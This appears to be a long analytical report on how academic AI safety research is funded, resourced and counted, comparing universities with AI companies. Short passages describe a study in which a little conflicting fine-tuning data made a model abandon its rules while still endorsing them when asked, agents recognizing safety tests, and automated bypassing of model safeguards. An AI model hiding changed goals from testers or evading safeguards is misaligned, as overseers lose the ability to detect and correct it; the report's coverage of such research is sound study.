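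The fund also won't pay for equipment that a group would use mainly after the project. A lab can therefore rent GPUs with the money, but it can't build a cluster for future students.

Each shortlisted applicant gets a research sponsor from the institute's staff, who helps improve the proposal and typically holds monthly calls with the team if the team wins a grant. The fund aims to attract people from fields such as economics and cognitive science. An experienced adviser may help a professor who has never worked on AI safety more than the computing credits do.

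### From 800 applications to 60 awards

The first round went through these steps:

1. By September 10, 2025, researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries had submitted more than 800 short expressions of interest.
2. The institute's research sponsors assessed them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity, and the institute shortlisted 101.
3. Shortlisted applicants had about a month to write a full proposal and a detailed budget with their sponsor's help.
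4. A panel that excluded the sponsors reviewed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions.
5. On February 20, 2026, the institute announced 60 awards to projects in eight countries.

About 7.5% of applications won funding. Only one in eight made the shortlist, but nearly 60% of the shortlisted proposals won. The institute's staff therefore had the most influence over who got money, since the independent panel saw only the proposals that staff had shortlisted.

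NSF funded 19% of academic computing proposals in fiscal 2025. The Alignment Project funded a smaller share of its applicants, partly because applying took so little work. Rejected applicants had only filled out a short form, but they also got no individual feedback.

Dividing £27 million among 60 projects gives an average of £450,000 each, or about $600,000. The true average may be lower, because the published figures don't clearly separate the size of the fund from the amount awarded. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* reports that the first round awarded over £27 million, but the government's February announcement, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026), describes the same sum only as available for research. If the £27 million includes the full £5 million in Amazon credits, the average cash grant was at most about £370,000.

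The February announcement also promised a second round that summer, but by August the AI Security Institute was telling researchers that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026. It still expected to offer other academic grants. Its existing Challenge Fund pays up to £200,000 per project, according to the institute's *Grants*, so it could not fully fund a £1 million proposal prepared for the second round.

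### What the university projects are studying

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are economists who work on mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design is the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a good result, such as the rules of a well-designed auction. Information design is the study of what each participant should know. With colleagues, they are modeling how an AI system's behavior adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs this creates between capability and safety.

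They are also studying what an AI system should remember. Unlike an employer, who can't make a worker forget something, a developer can build a system that forgets. For instance, a developer might erase an agent's memory of past safety tests so that it couldn't use them to recognize the next one. This kind of theoretical work needs almost no GPUs.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on optimizers, the rules that determine how training adjusts a model's weights. Many different sets of weights can fit the training data well, and researchers can't easily predict which of them an ordinary optimizer will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, whose behavior follows a known probability distribution. In principle, researchers could use this distribution to predict which sets of weights the method is likely to reach.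 The project will test the method at a larger scale and see whether it can steer training toward models that behave as intended.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy is developing a mathematical model of how training could produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi leads a study, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, of what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. That question also matters for DPO and other methods that train on preferences.

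None of these university projects appears to have published results from its grant yet, but the awards are less than a year old. One of the first results came from outside academia, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* by Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) at the research organizations Arcadia Impact and Resolution. The Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funded the work. The paper tests alignment midtraining, a popular method that continues a model's pre-training on documents describing how it should behave. Developers hope that the model will then behave well in situations that later training doesn't cover.

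In the main experiment, a model had to choose ships for fictional trading runs, either by following a charter of rules or by maximizing profit:

1. The team trained the model on 190 million tokens, including documents about dispatchers who follow the charter.
2. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.
3. When they tested it on cases where the motives conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.
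4. They repeated the fine-tuning after replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored profit over the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time.

The second model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the first, so a tester who only asked about its values would have missed the change. The setting is artificial, and Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use midtraining differently. But the result is a good reason not to rely on the method alone.

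The experiment also shows what larger budgets allow. The midtraining adjusted all of the model's parameters, about 110 billion. At the usual 16 bytes per parameter, that takes 1,760 gigabytes of memory, or at least 22 H100s.

### Buying GPUs or sharing them

Philanthropists sometimes pay for compute directly. In May 2025, Open Philanthropy recommended a three-year grant of $2,587,634 for Jacob Steinhardt's lab at the University of California, Berkeley, to buy compute. Steinhardt, his graduate students and other Berkeley affiliates will use the compute for AI safety research, according to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Compute Resources for AI Safety Research* (2025).

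At 2024 prices, the grant would buy ten machines with eight H100s each. That is 20 times as many GPUs as the typical academic could use. Running nonstop for three years, they would supply 2.1 million GPU-hours, twice what Voltage Park promised to all of NAIRR. Electricity, networking and repairs would reduce the number of machines the lab could afford, and renting would probably provide much less computing time. Still, a lab with its own hardware can start an experiment without writing a proposal or waiting for a committee to approve it.

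The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that led the safetywashing study, shares its hardware instead. Its cluster is free for research on the safety of machine learning, and a dedicated team helps users. By the end of 2024, the cluster had supported about 350 researchers and 109 papers, 77 of them that year, according to the center's *AISN #45* (2024).

The center listed 256 A100s on its website in September 2025. If it had the same number throughout 2024 and they were never idle, that year's papers used an average of about 29,000 GPU-hours each. The typical academic's four GPUs would take ten months to supply that many.

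The Center for AI Safety lists professors at Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich among the cluster's users. Researchers used it in one project to find an automated way to bypass the safeguards of GPT-4 and other models, and in another to detect a model's lies by asking it unrelated follow-up questions. David Bau, who directs NDIF, used the cluster for several interpretability papers. Not all of the 109 papers listed are university safety research, since they include the center's own work and a paper on detecting Android malware.

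In September 2025 the Center for AI Safety accepted new outside applicants to its cluster only if they already had an AI safety grant from Schmidt Sciences. By November 2026, the center's *Compute Cluster* listed only 80 A100s, less than a third of the earlier number. In the Pythia-1B timings, an H100 was about as fast as two A100s, so the Berkeley grant could buy one lab roughly twice as much computing power as the center now shares among all its users.

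A funder that buys hardware for one lab relies on that lab to use it well. A shared cluster serves more people and is less likely to sit idle, but its users depend on the operator to keep it running, and a student on a three-year project can't be sure the GPUs will still be available at the end.

### NSF and other US funders

The most direct US public funding for academic AI safety came from NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which supported research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that learn from data. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were partners in the program, and Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. In 2023, its first year, the program gave $10.9 million to 11 projects, according to the GRASP Lab, a robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania. The average grant was about $990,000, well above the Alignment Project's average.

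The NSF program covered much more than language models. One funded project, listed by GrantEngine, tests its methods on small self-driving vehicles and runs until July 2027. NSF (2023) set application deadlines in May 2023 and January 2024. NSF has since archived the program, so researchers can no longer apply, though existing projects continue.

The program's last deadline passed more than eight months before fiscal 2025 began, so NSF's tighter grantmaking in 2025 doesn't explain why the program stopped taking applications. But after NSF's funding rate fell that year, a safety researcher applying to one of its general programs instead was, on average, about a quarter less likely to succeed. Nobody appears to have measured the effect on safety research separately, which would require identifying safety projects scattered across many programs.

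A possible replacement is AI Forge, a joint plan by NSF and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Granted AI, a website about research grants, reported in 2026 that only universities would be eligible and that they would have to share their results as open source. The agencies expected to make several awards a year, each worth about $750,000 to $3 million and lasting up to one year. This design favors large laboratories, because a group without existing staff and equipment would struggle to hire people and spend $3 million well in a year.

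Private foundations other than Open Philanthropy also make large grants. The Hewlett Foundation gave $3.4 million to a University of Virginia team that studies whether AI models' benchmark scores predict what the models can do in a real biology laboratory, according to UVA School of Data Science's *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. The question is valuable because governments and companies use such scores to decide how dangerous a model is.

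Open Philanthropy funds a large share of this field. Besides the NSF program and the Berkeley grant, it helped pay for Cybench, the Princeton team's agent tests and the fact-editing research on GPT-2 XL. Academics who depend heavily on it could lose funding if its priorities change, and its views about which risks matter probably affect what they study.

### Money from AI companies

OpenAI contributed £5.6 million ($7.5 million) to the Alignment Project, which is 21% of the fund and enough for about 12 average awards. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that frontier developers are best placed to do research that requires their latest models and a great deal of compute. The company wants independent researchers to explore theories and unusual ideas, partly because these could still be useful if today's main methods stop working.

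Critics of company funding worry that it influences which topics academics study. A company can do this without interfering in the selection of projects, by choosing which funds to support. OpenAI's division of labor also leaves much of the research on its models to its own employees. A mathematical theory of incentives is much less likely to embarrass the company than an independent test of its latest product.

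A more innocent explanation for the emphasis on theory is that university groups have few GPUs and many good mathematicians, so they can do theory well. The institute had also published its research priorities before OpenAI joined.

OpenAI says its money doesn't influence selection and only increases the number of projects the fund can support. The timing supports this for the first round. Applications closed five months before the government announced OpenAI's contribution, so researchers are unlikely to have chosen their topics to please the company. Anthropic and Amazon, however, had backed the fund from the start.

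The fund has other safeguards. Many organizations contribute to it, the government's AI Security Institute runs it, and reviewers have to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. Five of the seven members of its advisory board work at universities. But the institute told applicants that some funders might add their own scoring methods. It also planned to decide any restrictions on publication case by case, depending partly on who was paying. A clear promise that no funder could delay or block a paper would have been better.

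Academics, like companies, can have conflicts of interest. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, is on the fund's advisory board, and LawZero, a nonprofit he founded, won one of the 60 awards. The board advises on the fund's general direction, while a separate selection board chooses the projects. This separation matters because the best advisers in a small field are often also strong applicants.

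There is little evidence on whether company money has changed what the fund supports. A proper test would compare successful and rejected proposals, and nobody appears to have published one. The midtraining study is slight evidence that it hasn't, since it found serious weaknesses in a popular alignment method and recommended more openness about how such research is done. But one study can't settle the question, especially one from outside a university.

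Companies also fund safety research through smaller programs. The table uses announcements from the Frontier Model Forum (*Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*), an industry group of frontier developers, and from two AI companies, Thinking Machines Lab (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026) and Mace AI (2026).

| Funder | Support | Research |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund (Frontier Model Forum) | More than $5 million for 11 recipients, including the California Institute of Technology | Biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content |
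| Thinking Machines Lab | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant | Safety of open-weight models |
| Mace AI | One PhD student at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew | Interpretability and methods for evaluating AI agents |

The Thinking Machines grants are up to 50 times as large as those in OpenAI's program for researchers. They pay for Tinker, the company's service for fine-tuning open-weight models, which replaces some of the access academics are losing as OpenAI closes its own fine-tuning service. One question the company suggests is whether fine-tuning can make a model better at defending computer systems without making it equally good at attacking them. Although Thinking Machines releases open-weight models and would benefit from evidence that they can be safe, the question is worth answering regardless of who funds the research.

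Mace AI's cofounder Greg Frank values university research partly because other people can inspect and verify the methods. That benefit depends on students being free to publish unwelcome results. A student funded by one company, with renewal due after a year, has more reason to avoid offending that company than a professor has to avoid offending a fund with many backers.

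## Counting safety researchers and papers

University groups account for about a fifth of AI safety researchers in one recent headcount, but about two-thirds of safety papers in one comparison with companies. The figures differ because the people who compiled them chose different organizations, definitions of safety and rules for dividing credit.

### A headcount of about 600

Stephen McAleese's forum post *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) updates a 2022 estimate of the field's size. It estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents (two half-time researchers count as one) work on technical AI safety research and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other nontechnical subjects.

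McAleese searched for organizations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then looked at each one's website, LinkedIn presence and publications. The number for each organization is an "intuitive guess" from this information. The technical list has 604 FTEs at organizations that were still active in September 2025. (The total printed under it, 645, is wrong. The rows add up to 629, including three closed organizations with 25 FTEs.)

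Sixteen of the active entries are university groups, which the table sorts by university.

| University | Groups | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| University of California, Berkeley | Center for Human-Compatible AI (10), Jacob Steinhardt (9), Dawn Song (5) | 24 |
| Stanford | Stanford Center for AI Safety | 20 |
| MIT | Algorithmic Alignment Group (10), Max Tegmark (5) | 15 |
| Cambridge | David Krueger | 15 |
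| Northeastern | David Bau | 12 |
| Wisconsin–Madison | Sharon Li | 10 |
| Peking University | Yaodong Yang | 10 |
| Carnegie Mellon | Vincent Conitzer | 8 |
| Harvard | AI Safety Student Team | 5 |
| New York University | He He | 4 |
| Massachusetts Amherst | Scott Niekum | 4 |
| George Washington University | Shi Feng | 3 |
| Louisville | Roman Yampolskiy | 1 |

These groups have 131 FTEs, or 21.7% of the total. Adding ACS, a group with ties to Charles University in Prague, would bring them to 136. The companies that train large models have fewer on this list, with 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. Most of the others work at nonprofits and startups. The largest entry is the UK's AI Security Institute, with 50.

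Universities have a smaller share of the nontechnical list. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two Cambridge centers and Stanford HAI account for 53 of its 489 FTEs, or about 11%. Even that may be too high, because a researcher at one of the Cambridge centers, which has 25 FTEs on the list, commented that perhaps a quarter of its work deals with the governance of very powerful AI.

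### Academics the headcount leaves out

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organizations rather than people who work on AI safety. Many academics do such work without calling it safety or belonging to a safety organization. The researcher also called the figure of 10 FTEs for the center a major undercount and estimated 18 technical FTEs. Some staff at safety organizations work on other things, which inflates the count, but the researcher expected the undercounting to matter more.

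McAleese agreed that the post uses the staff of safety organizations as a stand-in for the whole field. It leaves out, for example, a language model researcher who spends half the week on ordinary benchmarks and half on alignment methods. McAleese considered adding an "other" category for such people. The Berkeley researcher replied that the list also misses academics who work almost entirely on safety but don't advertise it.

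The objection seems right. The list omits Princeton, where researchers built the agent leaderboard and showed how DPO can undo safety training. It also omits ETH Zurich and Melbourne, where researchers study adversarial attacks. Its only Carnegie Mellon entry is a group that studies how AI agents interact, so it leaves out the team that developed randomized smoothing.

Correcting the Berkeley center's number raises the university share only from 21.7% to 22.7%. If the list undercounts every university group by the same proportion, the groups have about 236 FTEs, or a third of the total. But one correction is a weak basis for adjusting the other 15 groups, and the list may undercount companies too. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40 people, and another was surprised by how few people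 were listed for Anthropic. McAleese included only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability, and acknowledged that part-time contributors could add a lot.

Another reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had gone up since the 2022 post, and suggested the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. Part of that increase comes from a simpler model, which assumes each organization has always been its present size. For instance, the model counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, the year DeepMind was founded. But McAleese also found more organizations, so the current list is probably still incomplete.

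### Safety papers at three conferences

A 2026 study counted papers instead of people. It covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine learning conferences, accepted from 2019 onward, except those from NeurIPS 2026. The team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

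The classifier labeled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as AI safety. There were nine in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers, and 101 in 2023, or 1.5%. The number rose to 370 in 2024, 744 in 2025 and 999 at the first two conferences of 2026, where safety made up 8.3% of papers. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses a different set of conferences, found similar growth, from 34 safety papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Safety made up 6.4% of its 2025 papers, close to the first study's 6.1%.

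The table shows the largest of the study's 17 safety subjects, along with tests of dangerous capabilities.

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 20% |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | 13% |
| Red-teaming | 286 | 12% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 9% |
| Supervising models more capable than their supervisors | 164 | 7% |
| Tests of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2% |

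The other ten subjects account for 212 papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. NDIF, DPO, randomized smoothing and Cybench belong to four subjects in the table that make up 63% of the safety papers, so university groups have made important contributions in the areas where most conference research takes place.

The study defines safety fairly narrowly, concentrating on advanced models and on systems that pursue the wrong goals. *Obfuscated Gradients* examined nine defenses against adversarial examples that a single conference accepted in 2018. The study found only nine safety papers at three conferences the following year, which suggests that its classifier excluded most research on robust image classifiers. The classifier may well have excluded the randomized smoothing paper, which ICML accepted in 2019.

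Including ethics papers changes the count even more. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) collected 6,442 papers on the two subjects by searching for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then removing irrelevant results with a language model. Based on their keywords, 2,874 papers were purely about safety, 2,959 purely about ethics and 609 about both. The count from this collection could therefore be 2,874 for safety alone, 3,483 with the papers about both, or 6,442 with all the ethics papers.

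Defining AI safety research to include ethics probably raises universities' share of the count. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared leading companies with leading universities and concluded that only the academics still paid attention to ethics and bias in generative AI.

### Why most papers had no tracked safety organization

The conference study's team also looked for links to established safety organizations. They searched the first page and acknowledgments of about 2,300 of the safety papers for names on a list of safety organizations, fellowship programs and funders. A language model then classified each match as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgment or a passing mention.

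About 600 papers had a confirmed link to one of the listed organizations. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link, but in 2026 only 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one. The listed organizations published more papers every year, but other researchers' output grew much faster. The team estimates that it missed about 10% of affiliations. Correcting for this would raise the 2026 count only to about 167.

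This finding supports the Berkeley researcher's view that many people do safety research outside safety organizations, but it doesn't mean that academics wrote the other 804 papers. The team searched for names on its list, not for universities, so the 804 would include any paper from an unlisted company, even one written jointly with a university. The 150 aren't all from outside academia either, because they can include papers from Mila, an academic AI institute in Montreal, and from university groups with a grant from a listed funder. Open Philanthropy alone appears in the acknowledgments of 120 papers across all years.

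Two professors in the same department could therefore be classified differently because only one had a grant from Open Philanthropy. Measuring the academic share would require every author's affiliation, which the study doesn't report.

### Dividing the credit for a joint paper

Suppose a paper has ten authors. Six are at Berkeley, including the PhD student who led the work, three are at Google DeepMind, and one is at a nonprofit. If every organization with an author gets full credit, Berkeley and Google DeepMind each get one paper. If credit is divided equally among the authors, Berkeley gets 0.6 of a paper and Google DeepMind gets 0.3. If only the leading organization counts, Berkeley gets one and Google DeepMind gets none.

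The student might also have done the work as a fellow at MATS, a program that pairs new safety researchers with experienced mentors. The conference study treats a fellowship program as the host organization even if only the acknowledgments mention it, so MATS would get credit for a paper with six authors from Berkeley.

The choice of rule changes which organizations come out on top in the conference study:

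| Organization | Papers it led | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | not in the top three |
| Mila | 46 | not in the top three |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | not in the top three | 74 |
| Anthropic | not in the top three | 51 |

Google DeepMind had authors on 65 papers that it didn't lead. Company researchers often mentor or work with people elsewhere, so counting only the papers a company led understates its involvement. Counting every paper with a company author gives the company full credit even when its only contribution was one adviser's help.

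The study also applied its rule unevenly. It counted a company as a paper's leader only if the company's authors had led the work, but the team admits that it was deliberately lenient with noncorporate organizations. As a result, it credited Mila with leading some papers that Mila's members had only coauthored or mentored. Mila's count of 46 is too high, so its narrow lead over Google DeepMind isn't good evidence that an academic institute leads more safety papers than any company.

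AI preprints with both academic and industry authors are less common than they would be if authors teamed up at random. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) found that in a typical month, the number of these preprints was between 23% and 37% of the number expected from random teaming. The range rose to between 33% and 47% after the study reclassified papers with unknown affiliations, so missing affiliations had hidden some of the collaboration. These figures are for AI research in general, and the proportion in safety research may be different.

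### Three other datasets

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) tracks safety articles worldwide. It is a project of the Georgetown center on McAleese's nontechnical list. Strauss and colleagues compare five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington). *What holds AI safety together?*, by social science PhD students, maps who writes papers with whom.

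| Dataset | Period | Safety papers | Credit for joint papers | Result for universities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | 2019–2024 | About 56,000, calculated from national shares | Full credit to every organization with an author | Seven of the ten most productive organizations |
| Strauss and colleagues | January 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | In proportion to the number of authors, for most results | 63% to 67% of the papers |
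| *What holds AI safety together?* | 2015–2025 | 200, chosen by hand | A link between every pair of coauthors or their institutions | The best-connected institutions |

ETO finds about 24 times as many safety papers as the conference study, mainly because it covers far more publications and defines safety much more broadly. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* explains that ETO tries to include everything in the general area of safety and security, and that its classifier sometimes includes articles it shouldn't.

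Carnegie Mellon has the most articles in ETO's data, with 646, but only eight of the 604 FTEs on McAleese's list. Tsinghua University is second with 588 articles and isn't on that list. Among companies, Google leads with 363 articles, and Microsoft has 326. The German engineering company Robert Bosch has 93, while OpenAI and Anthropic are both outside the top ten, where the lowest total is 76. Bosch's rank above OpenAI and Anthropic shows that ETO's count measures something very different from the research on advanced models that McAleese had in mind.

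ETO's rankings also change a lot between editions. Google ranked first in the data for 2018 to 2023 but ranks seventh in the data for 2019 to 2024. The earlier edition had about 45,000 articles, 30% of them with an American author, or roughly 13,500. The newer edition has only 11,829 articles with an American author, even though American output was growing and the newer period replaces 2018 with 2024. ETO must have revised its classifier or its collection of articles, so Google's drop in rank is not evidence that Google cut back on safety research.

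### Reconciling the university and company totals

The totals in Strauss and colleagues are easy to misread. They describe a collection of 9,439 generative AI papers, of which 1,178 are about safety and reliability. Universities account for 795 of these and companies for 383. But the row labeled "All Generative AI" has 6,104 papers from universities and 2,157 from companies, which makes only 8,261. The missing papers number exactly 1,178, so the row must leave out the safety papers. The figures adjusted for authorship follow the same pattern:

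| | Universities | Companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety papers, unadjusted | 795 | 383 | 1,178 |
| Other generative AI papers, unadjusted | 6,104 | 2,157 | 8,261 |
| Safety papers, adjusted for authorship | 438 | 255 | 693 |
| Other generative AI papers, adjusted for authorship | 3,140 | 1,272 | 4,412 |

Universities wrote 67% of the safety papers before the adjustment and 63% after it. Safety made up about 17% of the companies' adjusted research total, compared with 12% for the universities.

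The adjustment removes about two-fifths of the safety papers because many of the coauthors work at institutions outside the eleven. Strauss and colleagues don't report how much of those coauthors' work is academic. The academic share also depends heavily on which institutions they selected, since a seventh university would have raised it and a sixth company would have lowered it. On McAleese's list, 60 of the 131 university FTEs are at universities other than the six selected, including those in David Bau's group at Northeastern.

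Companies lead by a wide margin when Strauss and colleagues count citations instead of papers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities. The true gap is probably larger, because the data appear to omit the main InstructGPT paper, which has about 13,000 citations, compared with 17,709 for all of OpenAI's generative AI research in the dataset. Citations measure attention, not how useful a paper is or how much its authors achieved with their resources.

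### Few papers, many connections

*What holds AI safety together?* uses only 200 papers, but they have 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. The students wanted the papers that people in the field consider essential, so they started with landmark papers, then searched social media, forums and Google Scholar, and checked their choices against four expert reading lists.

They linked any two institutions whose researchers had written a paper together, and made the link stronger when more authors were involved. The strength is ln(1 + A × B), where A and B are the numbers of authors from each institution. Five authors from each give 3.3, while nine from one and a single adviser from the other give 2.3.

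Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers in the collection, but their researchers mostly wrote papers with their own colleagues. Elite universities ranked highest for centrality, which here means having strong links to other well-connected institutions.

Fewer than 10% of authors had different affiliations on different papers, but they made up more than 60% of the best-connected quarter of all authors. Most had changed jobs mid-career, so the same researcher might count as an academic on one paper and as company staff on the next.

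One reader suggested that fellowship programs might explain some of the universities' prominence, because the programs use mentors from other institutions. The students agreed this was possible, since fellows may also list their graduate school as their affiliation even when they did the work elsewhere. The sample is small as well, since MATS alone has contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole collection. Adding them could change the map considerably.

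### Unpublished work and forum posts

Counts of papers miss research that companies don't publish. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included a paper if it was on a company's website or its first author worked for the company. They warn that unpublished research could be a significant gap. A company may not want to help competitors with a safety method that also makes models more useful, or show attackers how its defenses work. Its researchers may also not bother to write a paper.

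The gap probably varies by subject. Delaney and colleagues see few problems with publishing interpretability research but think some robustness research is safer kept private. A comparison based on papers may therefore underestimate companies' robustness work more than their interpretability work.

Even published company research is easy to miss. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* classified 86 posts from Anthropic's main research page, 59 from OpenAI's blog and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. A reader pointed out that many of Anthropic's safety posts appear only on a separate alignment site, which the analysis had not covered. Strauss and colleagues counted research posts on the Anthropic and OpenAI websites but did not search Meta's.

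Nonprofits and independent researchers also publish much of their work as forum posts and reports. The conference study leaves these out, along with workshop papers and preprints that the conferences haven't accepted. In more than seven years of proceedings, it found only nine papers on AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it can't be trusted. McAleese lists about ten FTEs at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that specializes in AI control.

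Searching by citation doesn't solve this problem. *i had claude read every ai safety paper since 2020* started with about 350 papers, found about 8,000 others that cited at least three of them, and used a language model to pick out the ones about safety. The database has grown to nearly 4,000 papers but still underrepresents blog posts and favors subjects close to those of the original 350.

Academics need papers to get jobs and grants, while company and nonprofit researchers often don't. Paper counts therefore probably overstate universities' share of the work. A headcount can include people who never publish, but McAleese's list relies on websites and LinkedIn to find them, and it misses academics who don't describe their work as safety research.

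### Chinese groups

The Berkeley researcher also told McAleese that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that explicitly describe their work as AI safety. Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University is the only Chinese university group on the technical list. Strauss and colleagues include no Chinese institutions.

ETO covers China much better. Its data include 6,772 safety articles with at least one author at a Chinese organization, or 12% of the total, and Tsinghua has a larger number of highly cited safety articles than any other institution. Even these figures are incomplete, because ETO omits articles published only in Chinese.

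Concordia AI, a Beijing organization that works on AI safety, uses a narrower definition that covers only risks from the most advanced models. In *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), it counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month and identified 11 key research groups. Its monthly count rose to about 36 by June 2025 and 57 by April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

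EconoTimes adds that China's research groups are concentrated at universities, so including them would probably raise the academic share of McAleese's headcount. Ten more university groups the size of Yang's would add 100 FTEs and bring that share from 22% to about 33%.

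## Comparing contributions with resources

The six leading American universities in the Strauss dataset wrote more safety papers than five leading AI companies, with far fewer GPUs. Whether that makes them unusually generous depends on how much a participant with few resources would normally give to a common good. A theory that economists developed by studying military alliances predicts that small members will give less than their share.

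### Why large allies pay more

In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg spent 1.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, showed that self-interest could explain such differences, which some Americans attributed to their country's superior morals.

They imagined two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, that face the same enemy and pay the same price for defense. Suppose Big Atlantis would buy 100 units of defense on its own and Little Atlantis would buy 40:

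1. The countries form an alliance. Each unit now protects both, so each enjoys 140 units.
2. At that level, another unit is worth less to either country than it costs, so both start to cut back.
3. Little Atlantis only ever wanted 40 units and gets more than that from its ally, so it stops buying altogether.
4. Big Atlantis cuts back to 100 units and pays for all of them.

The result is less extreme if Little Atlantis spends some of what it saves from free defense on its own forces. But Big Atlantis still pays a share of the costs that is larger than its share of the benefits.

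The alliance also buys too little defense, because each member considers only its own benefit. The same would happen with a safety method that costs $1 million to develop and is worth $300,000 to each of ten companies. Together they would gain $3 million, but no company would pay for it alone.

Across 14 NATO members, the rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share of it spent on defense was 0.49. Portugal was an exception, with the second-smallest economy but the second-highest share, 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser mention that Portugal was using its forces to suppress the independence movement in Angola, a private goal that also happened to add to NATO's strength.

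A small member may contribute a lot because it gains private benefits or because the members have agreed to share the cost of each addition. NATO members divided the cost of common pipelines and depots by negotiated percentages, and Norway paid about seven times as much as the United States relative to national income. Many of the smaller members also had such facilities on their own soil. In an emergency, a country may also keep up its own effort however much its allies do, as Britain did after American forces joined the Second World War.

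In AI safety, the companies resemble Big Atlantis because they have the most money and a serious accident could ruin their business. University groups would be an exception to the theory if their share of the contributions exceeded their share of the resources, even after allowing for who paid them and what they got in return. However, "large" in this theory means placing a high absolute value on the common good, which depends on concern as well as wealth. A professor who thinks AI could kill everyone may value safety work more than a richer colleague does.

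### Public and private parts of AI safety

The theory applies only to the extent that AI safety is a public good. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) find in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some parts of AI safety fit the definition much better than others. Knowledge from safety research fits well, because many people can use it at once and it is hard to keep from spreading. Compute, funding and skilled researchers don't fit, because one project's use of them leaves less for others and access to them can be restricted.

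NDIF has parts of both kinds: free software that anyone can copy, and GPUs that users have to queue for. A benchmark falls in between. One developer's tests don't stop another from running the same tasks, but the benchmark loses value for everyone if the answers end up in training data.

Companies keep much of their safety work secret, such as the details of a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons, and paper counts leave most of this work out. Competitors can't copy the filter, so the method isn't a public good. But if it prevents an attack, people who have never used the company's products benefit too. *On the Economic Theory of Alliances* (1975) calls defense spending with some private features an "impure" public good, and the term suits this kind of safety work.

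Companies may also keep a method private because it makes their models better. Blomquist and colleagues regard incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools that detect harmful output as fairly easy to separate from capability research, but they see alignment and reliability research as closely tied to it. A company therefore has commercial reasons to do some safety work on its own and not to publish it.

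### Burden ratios

A burden ratio is an actor's share of the total contribution divided by its share of the total resources. A ratio of 1 means the two shares are equal, and a ratio of 2 means the actor contributes twice its proportional share.

For the contribution, the calculation below uses the universities' 63% share of safety papers after Strauss and colleagues divided the credit among authors.

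Nobody publishes matching figures for these institutions' resources, so some of the values are assumptions:

- **Compute.** Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta's frontier lab together used the equivalent of about 5.5 million H100s at the end of 2025. It doesn't cover Microsoft, the fifth company in the comparison. The assumed figure for the universities is 500 H100s each, or 3,000 in total. That is about twice the size of Stanford's shared cluster, which has 248 H100s for more than 190 research groups, according to Stanford's *Marlowe Enables Next-Gen AI and Data-Driven Discovery at Scale*.
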